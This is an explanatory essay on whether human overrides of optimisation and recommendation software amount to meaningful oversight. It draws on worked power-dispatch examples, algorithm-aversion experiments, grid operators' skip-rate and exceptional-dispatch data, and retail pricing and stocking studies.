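# Human Override of Constrained Automated Decision Systems: Does It Provide Meaningful Oversight?

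## How an optimiser is bounded and how a person can overrule it

Many organisations leave routine choices to software that searches for the best option within limits people have set. Grid operators use such software to decide how much each power plant produces, and retailers use it to set prices and order stock. Courts, child welfare offices, job centres and recruiters use related systems that score a case and recommend what to do. In most of these places a person has the right to reject or change the result. Doing so is called an override, and defenders of these systems often cite it as a safeguard.

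Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as deliberate human activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. By this definition, oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. The least ambitious form is handover, where a person takes over once the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the person must spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, the person must override the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which people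 are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

Regulators and courts have their own tests of meaningful intervention. In the ordinary sense, oversight is meaningful when the person has the authority, information, time and competence to change outcomes, and does so when the system is wrong.

### Two power plants and one line

An electricity problem small enough to solve by hand contains all the parts of a constrained optimiser. A town needs 100 megawatts (MW). Plant A produces power at £20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and can deliver up to 80 MW, but the line that connects it to the town carries only 60 MW. Plant B costs £50 per MWh and could, for simplicity, supply the whole town. The software has to choose two numbers, the output *a* of plant A and the output *b* of plant B. These are the decision variables. The quantity it minimises, the hourly cost, is the objective:

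minimise 20*a* + 50*b*

subject to *a* + *b* = 100, *a* ≤ 80, *a* ≤ 60, and *a*, *b* ≥ 0.

The conditions in the second line are the constraints. Plant A is cheaper, so the best plan runs it at 60 MW, the most the power line can carry. Plant B supplies the other 40 MW, and the total cost is £3,200 an hour.

At this optimum the line limit binds, but plant A's capacity does not, because 20 MW of it is idle. The shadow price of a binding constraint is how much the objective would improve if the constraint were one unit looser. One more megawatt of line capacity would let power at £20 replace power at £50, so the line's shadow price is £30 an hour. This price holds only until the line can carry 80 MW. Beyond that, plant A has no more power to send and extra line capacity is worth nothing, so a better line can save at most £600 an hour.

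The line limit here is a hard constraint, which the software cannot exceed however much money it would save. A soft constraint lets the software exceed the limit at a set penalty. Suppose every megawatt above 60 carries a penalty of £10 an hour. Each extra megawatt then saves £30 and costs £10, so the best plan runs plant A at 80 MW. With a penalty of £100, the best plan stays at 60 MW, as it does under the hard limit. If plant B partly breaks down and can deliver only 30 MW, the hard limit leaves no solution, because the plants can supply only 90 of the 100 MW needed, and a person has to decide what to do. Under the soft limit, the software sends 70 MW down the line and counts a penalty of £1,000. Whoever set the penalty decided in advance how large a saving would justify a given risk to the line.

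Now an operator overrides the software and cuts plant A to 50 MW. Plant B makes up the difference, and the hourly bill rises by £300 to £3,500. The increase is the shadow price multiplied by the 10 MW withheld. Only a danger the model omits, such as a fire near the pylons, could justify the cut. If a failure of the line would cost £1 million, the cut pays for itself once it lowers the chance of failure in that hour by more than 0.03 percentage points.

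The operator who knows about the fire has private information. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, build a formal model around this idea, in which a company designs a recommendation algorithm and a manager decides whom to hire. The algorithm has recorded data about each applicant, and the manager has other knowledge, which may overlap with those data to any degree. But the manager may also have private preferences, such as for applicants who are easy to get along with. Similarly, an operator might cut plant A because a lightly loaded line makes for a quieter shift. On the day, this override looks identical to the one prompted by the fire, and only records of real dispatch decisions can show which kind is common.

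### Five ways to intervene

Cutting plant A by hand changes one output. The operator, or someone with more authority, could also act on other parts of the problem.

| Intervention | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the output | Set plant A to 50 MW | A 50, B 50; £3,500 an hour |
| Loosening a constraint | Raise the line limit from 60 to 65 MW | A 65, B 35; £3,050 an hour |
| Altering an input | Raise the demand forecast from 100 to 110 MW | A 60, B 50; £3,700 an hour |
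| Changing the objective | Add a charge of £40 per MWh for plant A's emissions | A 0, B 100; £5,000 an hour |
| Stopping the system | Switch off automatic dispatch | People must match supply to demand by hand |

Most of these appear in the literature on oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) mentions overwriting decisions and changing inputs. Gaube and colleagues list correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a decision and redesigning the system. They also distinguish real-time oversight, which acts on single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which changes the system so that future outputs improve.

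In the control room, a changed output lasts for one run. An hour later the software recommends 60 MW again, because it has no data about the fire. If the operator instead enters 50 MW as the line's limit, the dispatch is the same, but the change lasts until somebody remembers to restore the old limit. A new objective has a wider effect, since it can reverse the order in which the plants run on every future day.

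Altered inputs are the hardest to supervise. Correcting a stale demand forecast improves the calculation, but an operator can also enter a false forecast to get the answer they want. This overrules the software as much as setting the plants by hand, yet the log records it as a recommendation that a person accepted.

Stopping is sometimes the safest of the five. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants and flight decks, recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't be shut down in the air, so somebody or something must stabilise it. The town is in a similar position, because it still needs 100 MW after the operator switches off the dispatch software.

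### Which limits bind the person

A constraint written into the software limits the software's choices, but designers must decide separately whether it also limits the operator. The interface could test manual settings against the same limits, so that an operator could lower plant A to 50 MW but not raise it to 70 MW. It could accept manual settings unchecked, which would let the operator override even a hard constraint. Or it could give the operator a separate limit, such as 10 MW either side of the recommendation. The choice depends largely on the reason for the limit. If 60 MW is the most the line can carry without overheating, there is little reason to exempt the operator, unless the rating is out of date and the operator knows it. If 60 MW is a company's cautious policy, an emergency may justify exceeding it.

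A limit on each action does not limit the total, because *n* actions of size at most *c* can add up to *nc*. Suppose the operator may move plant A by at most 10 MW at a time, measured from its current setting. Six permitted moves can take it from 60 MW to zero. If the limit is measured from the software's recommendation instead, plant A cannot fall below 50 MW while the recommendation stays at 60 MW, but the cost still accumulates, and £300 an hour comes to about £2.6 million over a year. The same applies when the machine acts and the person sets the limit. Purchasing software that may place any order up to £1,000 without approval can spend £200,000 in 200 permitted orders.

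Closing this gap requires a limit on the running total or on the state that the actions produce. Bainbridge similarly recommends that checks on human error apply to the effects of actions, except where a fixed sequence of steps is essential, because this does not require assumptions about the strategy a person uses to reach those effects.

### Override rate and catch rate

The number of times staff override a system proves little by itself, though organisations can easily count it. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 30. The first knows the work and catches 18 of the 20 errors. The second picks 30 recommendations at random and catches 0.6 errors on average, since 2% are wrong.

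| | First reviewer | Second reviewer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 97% | 97% |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 3% |
| Needless overrides | 12 | 29.4 |

The second reviewer would catch no errors in somewhat more than half of all such batches. Suppose an error costs £3,000 if it stands and a needless override costs £300. The first reviewer then saves £54,000 and wastes £3,600. The second saves £1,800 and wastes £8,820, a net loss of about £7,000 compared with having no reviewer, or one who approves everything without reading it.

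McLaughlin and Spiess express the same point in their model. Write *R* for the recommendation, *D* for the decision the person takes, *Y* for the outcome that shows which decision was right, and ℓ for the loss from a bad decision. The expected loss then splits in two:

E[ℓ(*Y*, *D*)] = E[ℓ(*Y*, *R*)] + E[ℓ(*Y*, *D*) − ℓ(*Y*, *R*)]

The first term is the loss if everyone followed the software. The second is the change in loss when people depart from it, which is zero wherever they comply. A right to override reduces the total loss only if the second term is negative.

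People assisted by an algorithm often do not outperform both unassisted people and the algorithm alone. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues (2021), which found 53 articles that reported the performance of all three. Assisted people did best in only 16. In McLaughlin and Spiess's own online experiment, however, one algorithm did help people outperform both unassisted people and the best algorithm on its own. Participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several recommendation algorithms, and the best results came from one built on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure.

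To measure a catch rate, an organisation has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can re-examine a sample later, or plant known errors and see who finds them. But planted errors may make operators distrust the system. Bainbridge considered artificially increasing the number of computer failures to keep operators alert, and advised against it for this reason.

### Why reviewers miss errors

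A reviewer with full authority to intervene can still let errors through because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. An operator shows this bias if they see a temperature alarm from the line but leave plant A at 60 MW because the software set it there. An operator without an alarm is uninformed rather than biased, and that problem needs a different remedy.

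Working conditions can also push people towards accepting a system's decisions. Faas and colleagues asked domain experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or a little under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. These small design workshops were meant to find out what overseers need, so we can't tell from them how many grading errors participants missed. They do show how quickly people can run out of time for thorough checks. A right to override gives an overseer only the power to intervene. According to Sterz and colleagues, whose account Faas and colleagues draw on, an effective overseer also needs enough knowledge to see when to intervene, control over their own conduct (which a tired or drunk overseer lacks), and the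 intention to do the job properly.

Bainbridge's argument is more troubling because it implies that automation reduces the overseer's competence over time. Physical skills decay without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. An experienced operator who spends long enough watching an automatic system comes to perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people easily recall only what they use often, and they build this knowledge by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

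The operator also loses track of the plant's current state. Manual operators, she notes, would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Manual takeover also requires more skill than normal running, because it usually happens when something has already gone wrong.

Telling people to pay attention does not help much. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log fails too, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

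Bainbridge's hardest point is that even an alert operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions. A company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to verify that it is deciding well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, nobody can repeat its reasoning in real time. Bainbridge calls checking it "an impossible task". That seems right for an operator who tries to redo the calculation, but the objection is weaker for one who looks for things the calculation leaves out. The operator who knows about the fire, for example, does not need to solve the dispatch problem faster than the software.

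In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge suggests that operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators, and that the computer could decide at a pace and by methods that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Where a failure would unfold within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If none is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she would not build the plant. Her remedies are expensive, and the best automated systems, in which people rarely have to step in, may need the most spending on training. The paper draws on other people's studies and industrial experience and reports no experiment of its own, so it does not give a rate at which operators lose skill.

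### Why people reject good advice

People also err by relying too little on algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named people's reluctance to use an algorithm that forecasts better than the human alternative. In their first experiment, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. All then chose whether their pay for ten more forecasts would depend on the model's predictions or their own.

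The model was the better choice in every condition of all five studies. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the business-school task and 90–97% more in a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. Across the studies, people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them saw it do better overall. Seeing the model err reduced confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human err, usually by more, reduced confidence in the human in only one.

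Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and point to everyday reliance on services such as Netflix and Google Search. Their finding is easier to reconcile with the 2015 experiments than the two papers' titles suggest. Most participants in those experiments who knew nothing of the model's record chose it, and the aversion set in once people had seen it make mistakes. This is a problem for oversight, because a reviewer's job is to find a system's mistakes.

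### Forecasts that people may change only a little

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; in the 2018 volume of *Management Science*), by the same team, tested a way to reduce that aversion by letting people change a model's forecasts within a fixed bound. Participants used nine variables to predict real high-school students' percentiles on a standardised mathematics test. They knew that the model used the same variables and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they were paid more for more accurate forecasts.

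In the first study, 288 participants each had 20 forecasts to make. One group had to choose between using the model unchanged and using their own forecasts, and 32% chose the model. In a second group, participants could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. Another group could change any 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount, and 73% chose it. Both groups that could change the model's forecasts were more accurate than the group that could not.

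A second study, with 816 online participants, varied how far people could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who could not change them, 47% chose to use the model. Of those who could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, shares that do not differ significantly. Participants with the 2-percentile limit who chose the model moved its forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

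In the third study, 818 people made two rounds of ten forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned each person a method for the first round, told them the average error of those forecasts, and then let them choose a method for the second. The average errors in the second round were as follows.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, adjustable by up to 10 | 17.90 |
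| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, adjustable without limit | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.50 |

Participants chose these methods themselves from the options available, so the comparison is not controlled. The first round, which assigned methods at random, supports part of it. People with unlimited freedom to adjust made significantly larger errors than the unaltered model, while the errors of those with a bound of 10 did not differ significantly from the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the model's forecasts worse. The bound helped because it led people to use a good model and kept the harm from their adjustments small.

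The result applies only narrowly to oversight, because the participants were laypeople with no information that the algorithm lacked, such as news of a fire. Even a perfect reviewer in their place would hardly have intervened. Dietvorst and colleagues say that tight limits may not help when forecasters know something important that the algorithm does not. An operator who may shift plant A by only 2 MW might gladly accept the software and still be unable to protect the line.

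Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the test with 157 students who forecast share prices, and also compared changing the algorithm's output with changing its input. Of the students who had no influence over the algorithm, 44% used it, compared with 69% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to €5, on an average price of €100. Of those who could instead choose how heavily it weighed market sentiment, 58% used it. That was not a significant increase, but with about 50 students in each group the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The students who could adjust the forecasts did not improve them. Their average error was €13.52, compared with €13.40 for the algorithm alone. Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that designers might give users only the illusion of control, to win acceptance without any loss of accuracy.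 That may serve a firm that wants its staff to use a good forecast, but it would leave a reviewer unable to stop the algorithm when it is wrong.

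## Electricity control rooms that depart from the dispatch software

Unlike the participants in the forecasting experiments, control-room engineers often have information that their software lacks, and they can act on it within minutes. The grid operators of Great Britain and California publish figures on how often and how far their engineers depart from the cheapest plan. These figures show how people use a right to override in ordinary work.

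### The problem the software solves

Dispatch software solves a larger version of the two-plant problem, called security-constrained dispatch. For each plant *i* it chooses an output *gᵢ* and a reserve *rᵢ*, which is capacity held back for emergencies. If plant *i* costs *cᵢ* per MWh and has capacity *Kᵢ*, total demand is *D* and the grid needs reserve *R*, the core of the problem is:

minimise Σ *cᵢgᵢ*

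subject to Σ *gᵢ* = *D*, Σ *rᵢ* ≥ *R*, and *gᵢ* + *rᵢ* ≤ *Kᵢ* for every plant.

Ramping limits cap how much each plant's output can change from one period to the next. Power flows must stay within line limits after a fault as well as in normal running. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's grid, plans for the loss of a double circuit at each bottleneck, as NESO's *Skip rates* explains.

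A cheap 100 MW plant that holds back 30 MW to meet the reserve condition can produce only 70 MW, so a more expensive plant has to supply the rest. Anyone who compares only prices in the public records will see cheap capacity left unused, although nobody has made a mistake.

### Skip rates in Great Britain

NESO corrects imbalances between supply and demand through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which power plants and batteries name prices for raising or lowering their output. A skip occurs when the control room accepts one price when a cheaper alternative was available. To calculate the skip rate, NESO works out the cheapest set of actions that would have met the need in each five-minute period. The skip rate is the share of the energy in that set that the control room did not use.

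NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) gives an example in which the control room needs 5 MWh and can choose among eleven 1 MWh blocks, numbered from cheapest to most expensive. It takes blocks 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. Blocks 3 and 4 were among the cheapest five, so they count as skipped, and the skip rate is 2/5, or 40%. But block 3 belongs to a plant that is standing by to steady the grid's frequency, and the control room took one of the more expensive blocks to prepare a plant for the same job. Leaving out both blocks reduces the need to 4 MWh and the skipped energy to 1 MWh, so the rate falls to 25% even though the engineers' decisions are the same.

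NESO has revised these exclusions several times. In 2023 its predecessor hired the consultancy LCP Delta to examine complaints about skipping, and LCP Delta later moved the calculation to five-minute periods. The data NESO has published since December 2024 exclude, in stages, offers from wind farms, units trapped behind network constraints, actions taken to protect the network rather than to balance energy, and plants that need more than half an hour's notice. A sixth stage, added in 2025, removes plants used for frequency response, but the headline rate uses only the first five. NESO lacks the data to recalculate earlier rates, so older figures cannot be compared with current ones.

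Battery owners brought the issue to public attention in August 2023, when a trade body, the Electricity Storage Network, complained in an open letter that large batteries had an average skip rate of 80% over the previous winter and spring, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023). When the control room passes over batteries' cheaper offers, their owners lose income and consumers pay for more expensive ones. Many in the industry want batteries to have the same skip rate as fossil-fuel plants. Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, declined to set targets by technology. *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (Dyke, 2026) instead sets a target average of 30% across all technologies for January to June 2026.

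The overall skip rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% that December, according to Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports a fall for batteries too, and attributes it to changes in NESO's operations and the grid code. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reports the opposite trend. Both could be right if the battery rate rose during 2026 but stayed below its level of a year earlier.

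NESO argues that many skips are unavoidable and that some save money. Savings can arise with batteries in a region that has more power than its lines can export. When the control room tells such a battery not to discharge, the battery keeps its energy, and its owner tries to sell it again in the next half-hour. In an invented example, holding back the battery costs £200 per half-hour, or £2,400 over a six-hour bottleneck. Letting it discharge and turning down another generator instead costs £500 per half-hour, but the battery is empty after two hours, so the total is only £2,000. An engineer who plans ahead saves £400, but the method for counting skips judges each five-minute period separately and records two hours of skips. NESO's shortlist of remedies includes turning down generators before batteries in such places, which would make a rule of what some engineers already do.

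The skip rate also differs from the override rate. It compares the control room's decisions with a plan that NESO calculates afterwards, which may differ from the one the software recommended at the time. Following poor software advice produces a skip, and overriding that advice to choose a cheaper unit may prevent one. We therefore cannot learn from the British figures how often engineers override their software or how often they are right to do so.

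### Exceptional dispatch and adjusted forecasts in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, has a market monitoring department that counts interventions by operators. In an exceptional dispatch, an operator orders a plant to start, keep running or change its output because the optimiser's result may not resolve a reliability problem. According to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), energy from these dispatches equalled 0.41% of demand in 2025.

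Most of this energy did not displace cheaper energy the optimiser had chosen. About 59% came from plants that operators had switched on at minimum output, largely to support voltage. Another 28% was cheap enough that the market would probably have selected it anyway. The remaining 13% cost more than the market price and came mainly from testing, often of new plants that had not yet begun to submit bids.

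Operators can also block the software's instructions before they reach a plant. In 2025 about 63% of the start, stop and reconfiguration instructions they blocked were shutdowns, so they mostly kept plants running that the software would have shut down. The market monitor attributes blocked instructions to faulty measurements, failures in the information systems, and gaps in the software, which does not fully represent pumped-storage plants.

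These counts omit the largest intervention, the changes CAISO's operators can make to the demand forecast before the optimiser runs. In the hour before 7 pm, they added about 1,400 MW on average to the forecast used in the 15-minute market, but only about 430 MW in the 5-minute market that follows. The 15-minute run therefore schedules capacity for demand that the 5-minute run largely leaves out, and this spare capacity is available if demand jumps or solar output drops. As with the altered forecast in the two-plant example, a log of rejected outputs would record no departure from the software.

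| CAISO area | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from exceptional dispatch, share of demand | 0.34% | 0.41% |
| Excess cost of exceptional dispatch | $8.7 million | $8.4 million |
| Largest average evening addition to the 15-minute forecast | about 1,800 MW | about 1,400 MW |
| Largest average morning addition to the 15-minute forecast | about 70 MW | about 770 MW |

Exceptional dispatch is hard to compare with the forecast additions, because one is energy delivered and the other is a change to a forecast, but they differ greatly in scale. Exceptional dispatch averaged only 190 MW in the last quarter of 2025, even after rising 129% in a year, according to CAISO's *Q4 2025 Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). The forecast additions also raised prices in the 15-minute market above those in the 5-minute market, and the $8.4 million does not include this effect. The size and frequency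 of the additions made CAISO an outlier among the western grid areas that share its real-time market.

### Missing constraints

Departures from the cheapest plan are easiest to defend when the model omits a real constraint. CAISO's *Section 10 Market Manual Adjustment* gives unmodelled constraints as the main reason for exceptional dispatch. It also lists transmission problems caused by fires, so the earlier example of a fire near pylons has real counterparts.

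Such overrides also show where the model needs repair. If operators repeatedly pay an extra $500 an hour to run the same plant for voltage support, they evidently think the support is worth at least that much. Engineers can add a voltage constraint and rerun the optimiser on the days in question. If it then makes the same choices as the operators, the model lacked that constraint. If its choices still differ, the operators either knew something else or were mistaken.

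NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* reports statistical tests of 25 hypotheses about the causes of skips, completed in April 2026. NESO generally called an effect strong if it changed the skip rate by more than 2% or accounted for more than 5% of the energy skipped or accepted out of price order, though it also used other measures and some judgement. Three causes had a strong effect: frequency response, reserve services, and the way the control room divides energy between zones.

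In the first two cases, the measure of skips omits the constraint, though the dispatch software may include it. The cheapest plan that NESO calculates afterwards uses capacity that the engineers needed to hold back. Correcting the measure lowers the reported skip rate without changing any decisions, as in the example with eleven blocks.

Engineers can also lack information about a known constraint. A battery can deliver only the energy it has stored, but until recently NESO received limited data on how much each battery held. New rules require owners to report how much energy their batteries can deliver or absorb, and give them until 5 November 2026 to comply. If engineers skip batteries less often once these data arrive, some of what looked like excessive caution was a sensible response to uncertainty.

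### Slow or awkward software

British control room engineers used to have a practical reason to prefer large power stations, because sending many small instructions by hand takes longer than sending a few large ones. In December 2023 NESO introduced the Open Balancing Platform, which can send hundreds of instructions with one command. At first it served only batteries and small units. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the average daily volume dispatched from batteries rose by 425% and the number of instructions to them by 1,347%. The average instruction therefore became almost two-thirds smaller, as one would expect if the work of sending instructions had discouraged engineers from using small units.

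The volumes alone do not prove that the new software helped, because the battery fleet was growing and NESO also assigned extra staff to batteries and extended a 15-minute limit on instructions to 30 minutes. Modo Energy's *Skip rates* (2024), which uses an older measure, provides a better comparison. Between December 2023 and August 2024, the battery skip rate fell from 90% to 76% overall, but only from 97% to 91% for actions that dealt with network problems, which still relied on manual dispatch. Those actions may have been harder for other reasons too, but the difference suggests that the software helped.

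The new platform has not removed the problem. In its own analysis, NESO found that characteristics of the platform had a moderate effect on skips, as did the older dispatch system's advice and failures in the links to plants. NESO also commissioned an independent review of dispatch at the request of the regulator, Ofgem. In its summary of one resulting initiative, NESO warned that the complexity facing operators "will soon exceed un-aided human cognitive capacity". Bainbridge raised the same objection to asking people to check a computer's work, which NESO's engineers must do every day.

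### Excessive caution

Engineers have reason to be careful because a blackout would do far more harm than a slightly more expensive hour of power, but they could still hold back more capacity than the risk justifies. NESO tested whether individual engineers' decisions explained skips and found only a weak effect. Caution could still be a cause, because a comparison between engineers cannot detect a habit they all share. NESO also found that keeping spare capacity before the evening peak had a moderate effect, with a clear relationship for some units.

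In California, CAISO ran a pilot programme to minimise forecast adjustments in its real-time market. In January and February 2026, operators used them less than 1% of the time, and the average addition at peak hours was 50 MW, compared with 1,400 MW in 2025, according to CAISO's *Market Performance Planning Forum* (2026). CAISO described the market as relatively quiet that winter despite a major storm. Operators therefore managed without about 96% of the 2025 addition, which suggests that much of it was unnecessary, at least in winter.

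CAISO's software already buys spare ramping capacity through a soft constraint meant to cover most forecast errors. In 2025, the price of upward capacity in the 15-minute market was above zero in only 0.4% of intervals across the areas that had passed a resource test. The software could nearly always get the full amount required, so operators who added more by hand were either guarding against rarer events or duplicating existing protection. This evidence is imperfect because the adjusted forecasts themselves affected those prices.

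The pilot's results are also limited because January and February lack the summer heat that strains California's grid, and because operators may have relied more on other interventions, such as exceptional dispatch. CAISO recorded 156,062 MWh of exceptional dispatch in January 2026 and 136,833 MWh in February, or averages of roughly 210 and 204 MW, somewhat above the previous quarter's level. But the earlier increase was at least partly due to one group of wind farms. In the last quarter of 2025, this group supplied more than 60% of the exceptional dispatch energy that the market would probably have chosen anyway. Operators also made significantly smaller or fewer adjustments to the day-ahead commitment forecast in May to July 2026 than a year earlier, according to Hildebrandt (2026), in *Department of Market Monitoring Update*, so they did not simply shift their adjustments to the day-ahead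 process.

### Records that would separate the explanations

The public evidence partly supports all three explanations. California's operators often act on constraints missing from the model, and Britain's older software made small units awkward to use. Caution seems to have played a large part in California's forecast adjustments. To tell which cause explains a particular override, researchers would need the software's original recommendation, every change to its inputs, the final decision, and a reason the engineer recorded before the outcome was known. The lack of any central record of dispatch reasoning prompted a NESO project, according to the Energy Networks Association. NESO also withholds its constraint data because they are sensitive and market rules restrict their release, so outsiders cannot rerun the decisions.

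Complete records would let analysts tell these explanations apart. If the model lacked a constraint, adding it should make the software reproduce the engineers' choice. If the software is awkward to use, engineers should depart from it more often when a plan needs many instructions in a short time, and less often after an upgrade, even for the same units in similar conditions. If engineers are too cautious, their spare capacity should go unused on nearly all occasions, including those when the forecast was badly wrong.

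Reserve capacity is held for rare events, so unused reserve does not prove that engineers were too cautious. A grid operator could learn more by removing routine additions to the forecast on randomly chosen days, including some in summer, and comparing costs and near-shortages with those on ordinary days. Engineers could still add capacity when they saw a specific danger, and would record what they saw.

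## Shop managers who change recommended prices and orders

Retailers can measure the value of overrides more directly than grid operators can, by letting managers' changes take effect for some products, ignoring them for others chosen at random, and comparing the profits. Several companies have run such experiments. Records from the fashion chain Zara show in unusual detail which recommendations managers reject, although Zara did not run an experiment of this kind.

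### Clearance sales at Zara

Zara ends each season with a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks. One manager for each country, supported by a small committee, changes the prices, usually once a week. In 2008 Zara began to introduce software that forecasts demand and searches for the prices that will bring in the most revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied what the managers did with the software's recommendations.

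The software recalculates every week with the latest figures. Its planned sales cannot exceed the remaining stock, and its prices must follow Zara's rules. Products of the same kind that had the same price during the season form a cluster, such as the basic tops that sold for €19.95. A cluster's price may fall during the sale but never rise, and all its products must change price together. The €19.95 tops may become as cheap as the €14.95 tops but never cheaper. Once two clusters have the same price, their prices must stay equal until the sale ends.

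Managers could replace any recommended price, and the software then recalculated expected revenue. The pricing rules made some of these overrides irreversible. If a manager cut the €19.95 tops to €14.95, the software could not raise the price a week later or separate the two clusters again. An early price cut at Zara therefore tightens the constraints on every later week, whereas a changed output in the control room lasts for only one run.

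A 2008 pilot of Zara's pricing software in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the software willingly. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers had to use the software but could override it, while franchise managers could ignore it.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed 374,366 pricing decisions on women's clothing from seven campaigns between winter 2010 and winter 2013. The data cover 56 countries at the start and 84 by the end. In the first campaign, managers of Zara's own stores overrode 39.0% of recommendations and franchise managers overrode 53.6%. Most of these overrides were price cuts. Often the software recommended leaving a price alone but the manager lowered it. The median recommended markdown was zero, and the median markdown managers chose was about 20%.

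Before the software arrived, managers divided the remaining stock by current weekly sales to see when it would run out, and cut the price if that date fell after the end of the sale. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock, but selling everything can be a mistake. If a shop has 100 coats and can sell 60 of them at €50 or all 100 at €25, the higher price brings in €3,000 and the lower one €2,500. The shop should keep the higher price even if the 40 leftover coats are worth nothing, but managers following the old rule would have cut it.

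Managers kept following the old rule after they had the software. Each extra week that a product's stock would last raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point in both own stores and franchises, and also made the overrides larger. Each extra price category, which meant another price to set, raised the chance of an override by 2.6 percentage points among own-store managers but lowered it by 1.5 points among franchise managers, who seem to have left the more complicated cases to the software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that own-store managers, who all worked at headquarters in Spain, may have felt a need to prove themselves to their colleagues.

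Habit explains this pattern better than private information does. A manager who knew about a local festival would have reason to override that week, however much stock was left. But the study did not measure how much revenue each override gained or lost, and its authors acknowledge that they cannot prove which bias caused the pattern. The software's forecasts may also have been worse for slow-selling products, which would have justified some of the cuts.

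### Showing managers the objective

Zara's software had copied the layout of the old reports, so managers still saw mostly stock and sales figures. In summer 2011 Zara added the quantity the software was maximising, expressed as clearance revenue divided by the value of the initial stock at full price. This had no significant effect on overrides. A year later Zara put the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year beside it. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that among managers of Zara's own stores.

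The quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least raised their adherence by 15.3 points, while adherence fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this difference may be chance, because people with unusually low or high scores in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next. That would not explain the average rise. But the estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised trial, because Zara made both changes everywhere at once and the comparison group, managers of its own stores, had helped to design them.

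Average adherence was still below 70% after these changes. Clearance revenue relative to stock was higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who deviated more often earned less. Both findings fit the pilot's result, though countries and seasons differ in many ways besides how often managers override.

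Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite a case from Fisher and Raman's 2010 book *The New Science of Retailing*. A consumer electronics company gave its experts an inventory system, and after a year they were overriding more than 80% of its recommendations. The experts had the power to change outcomes and used it often, but the override rate alone doesn't show whether they were correcting bad orders or discarding good ones. Fisher and Raman present the case as a failure to introduce new software properly.

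### Car parts the software wanted to remove

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested whether merchants at an American retailer of replacement car parts were right to override its software. The software flagged poorly selling parts for removal from particular stores. The merchants, who decide what each store stocks, rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts.

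The retailer honoured the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They lowered profits on mature and declining products, which made up most of the range, but raised profits on products new to the market. George Mason University, where Kushwaha teaches, puts that gain at more than 23%.

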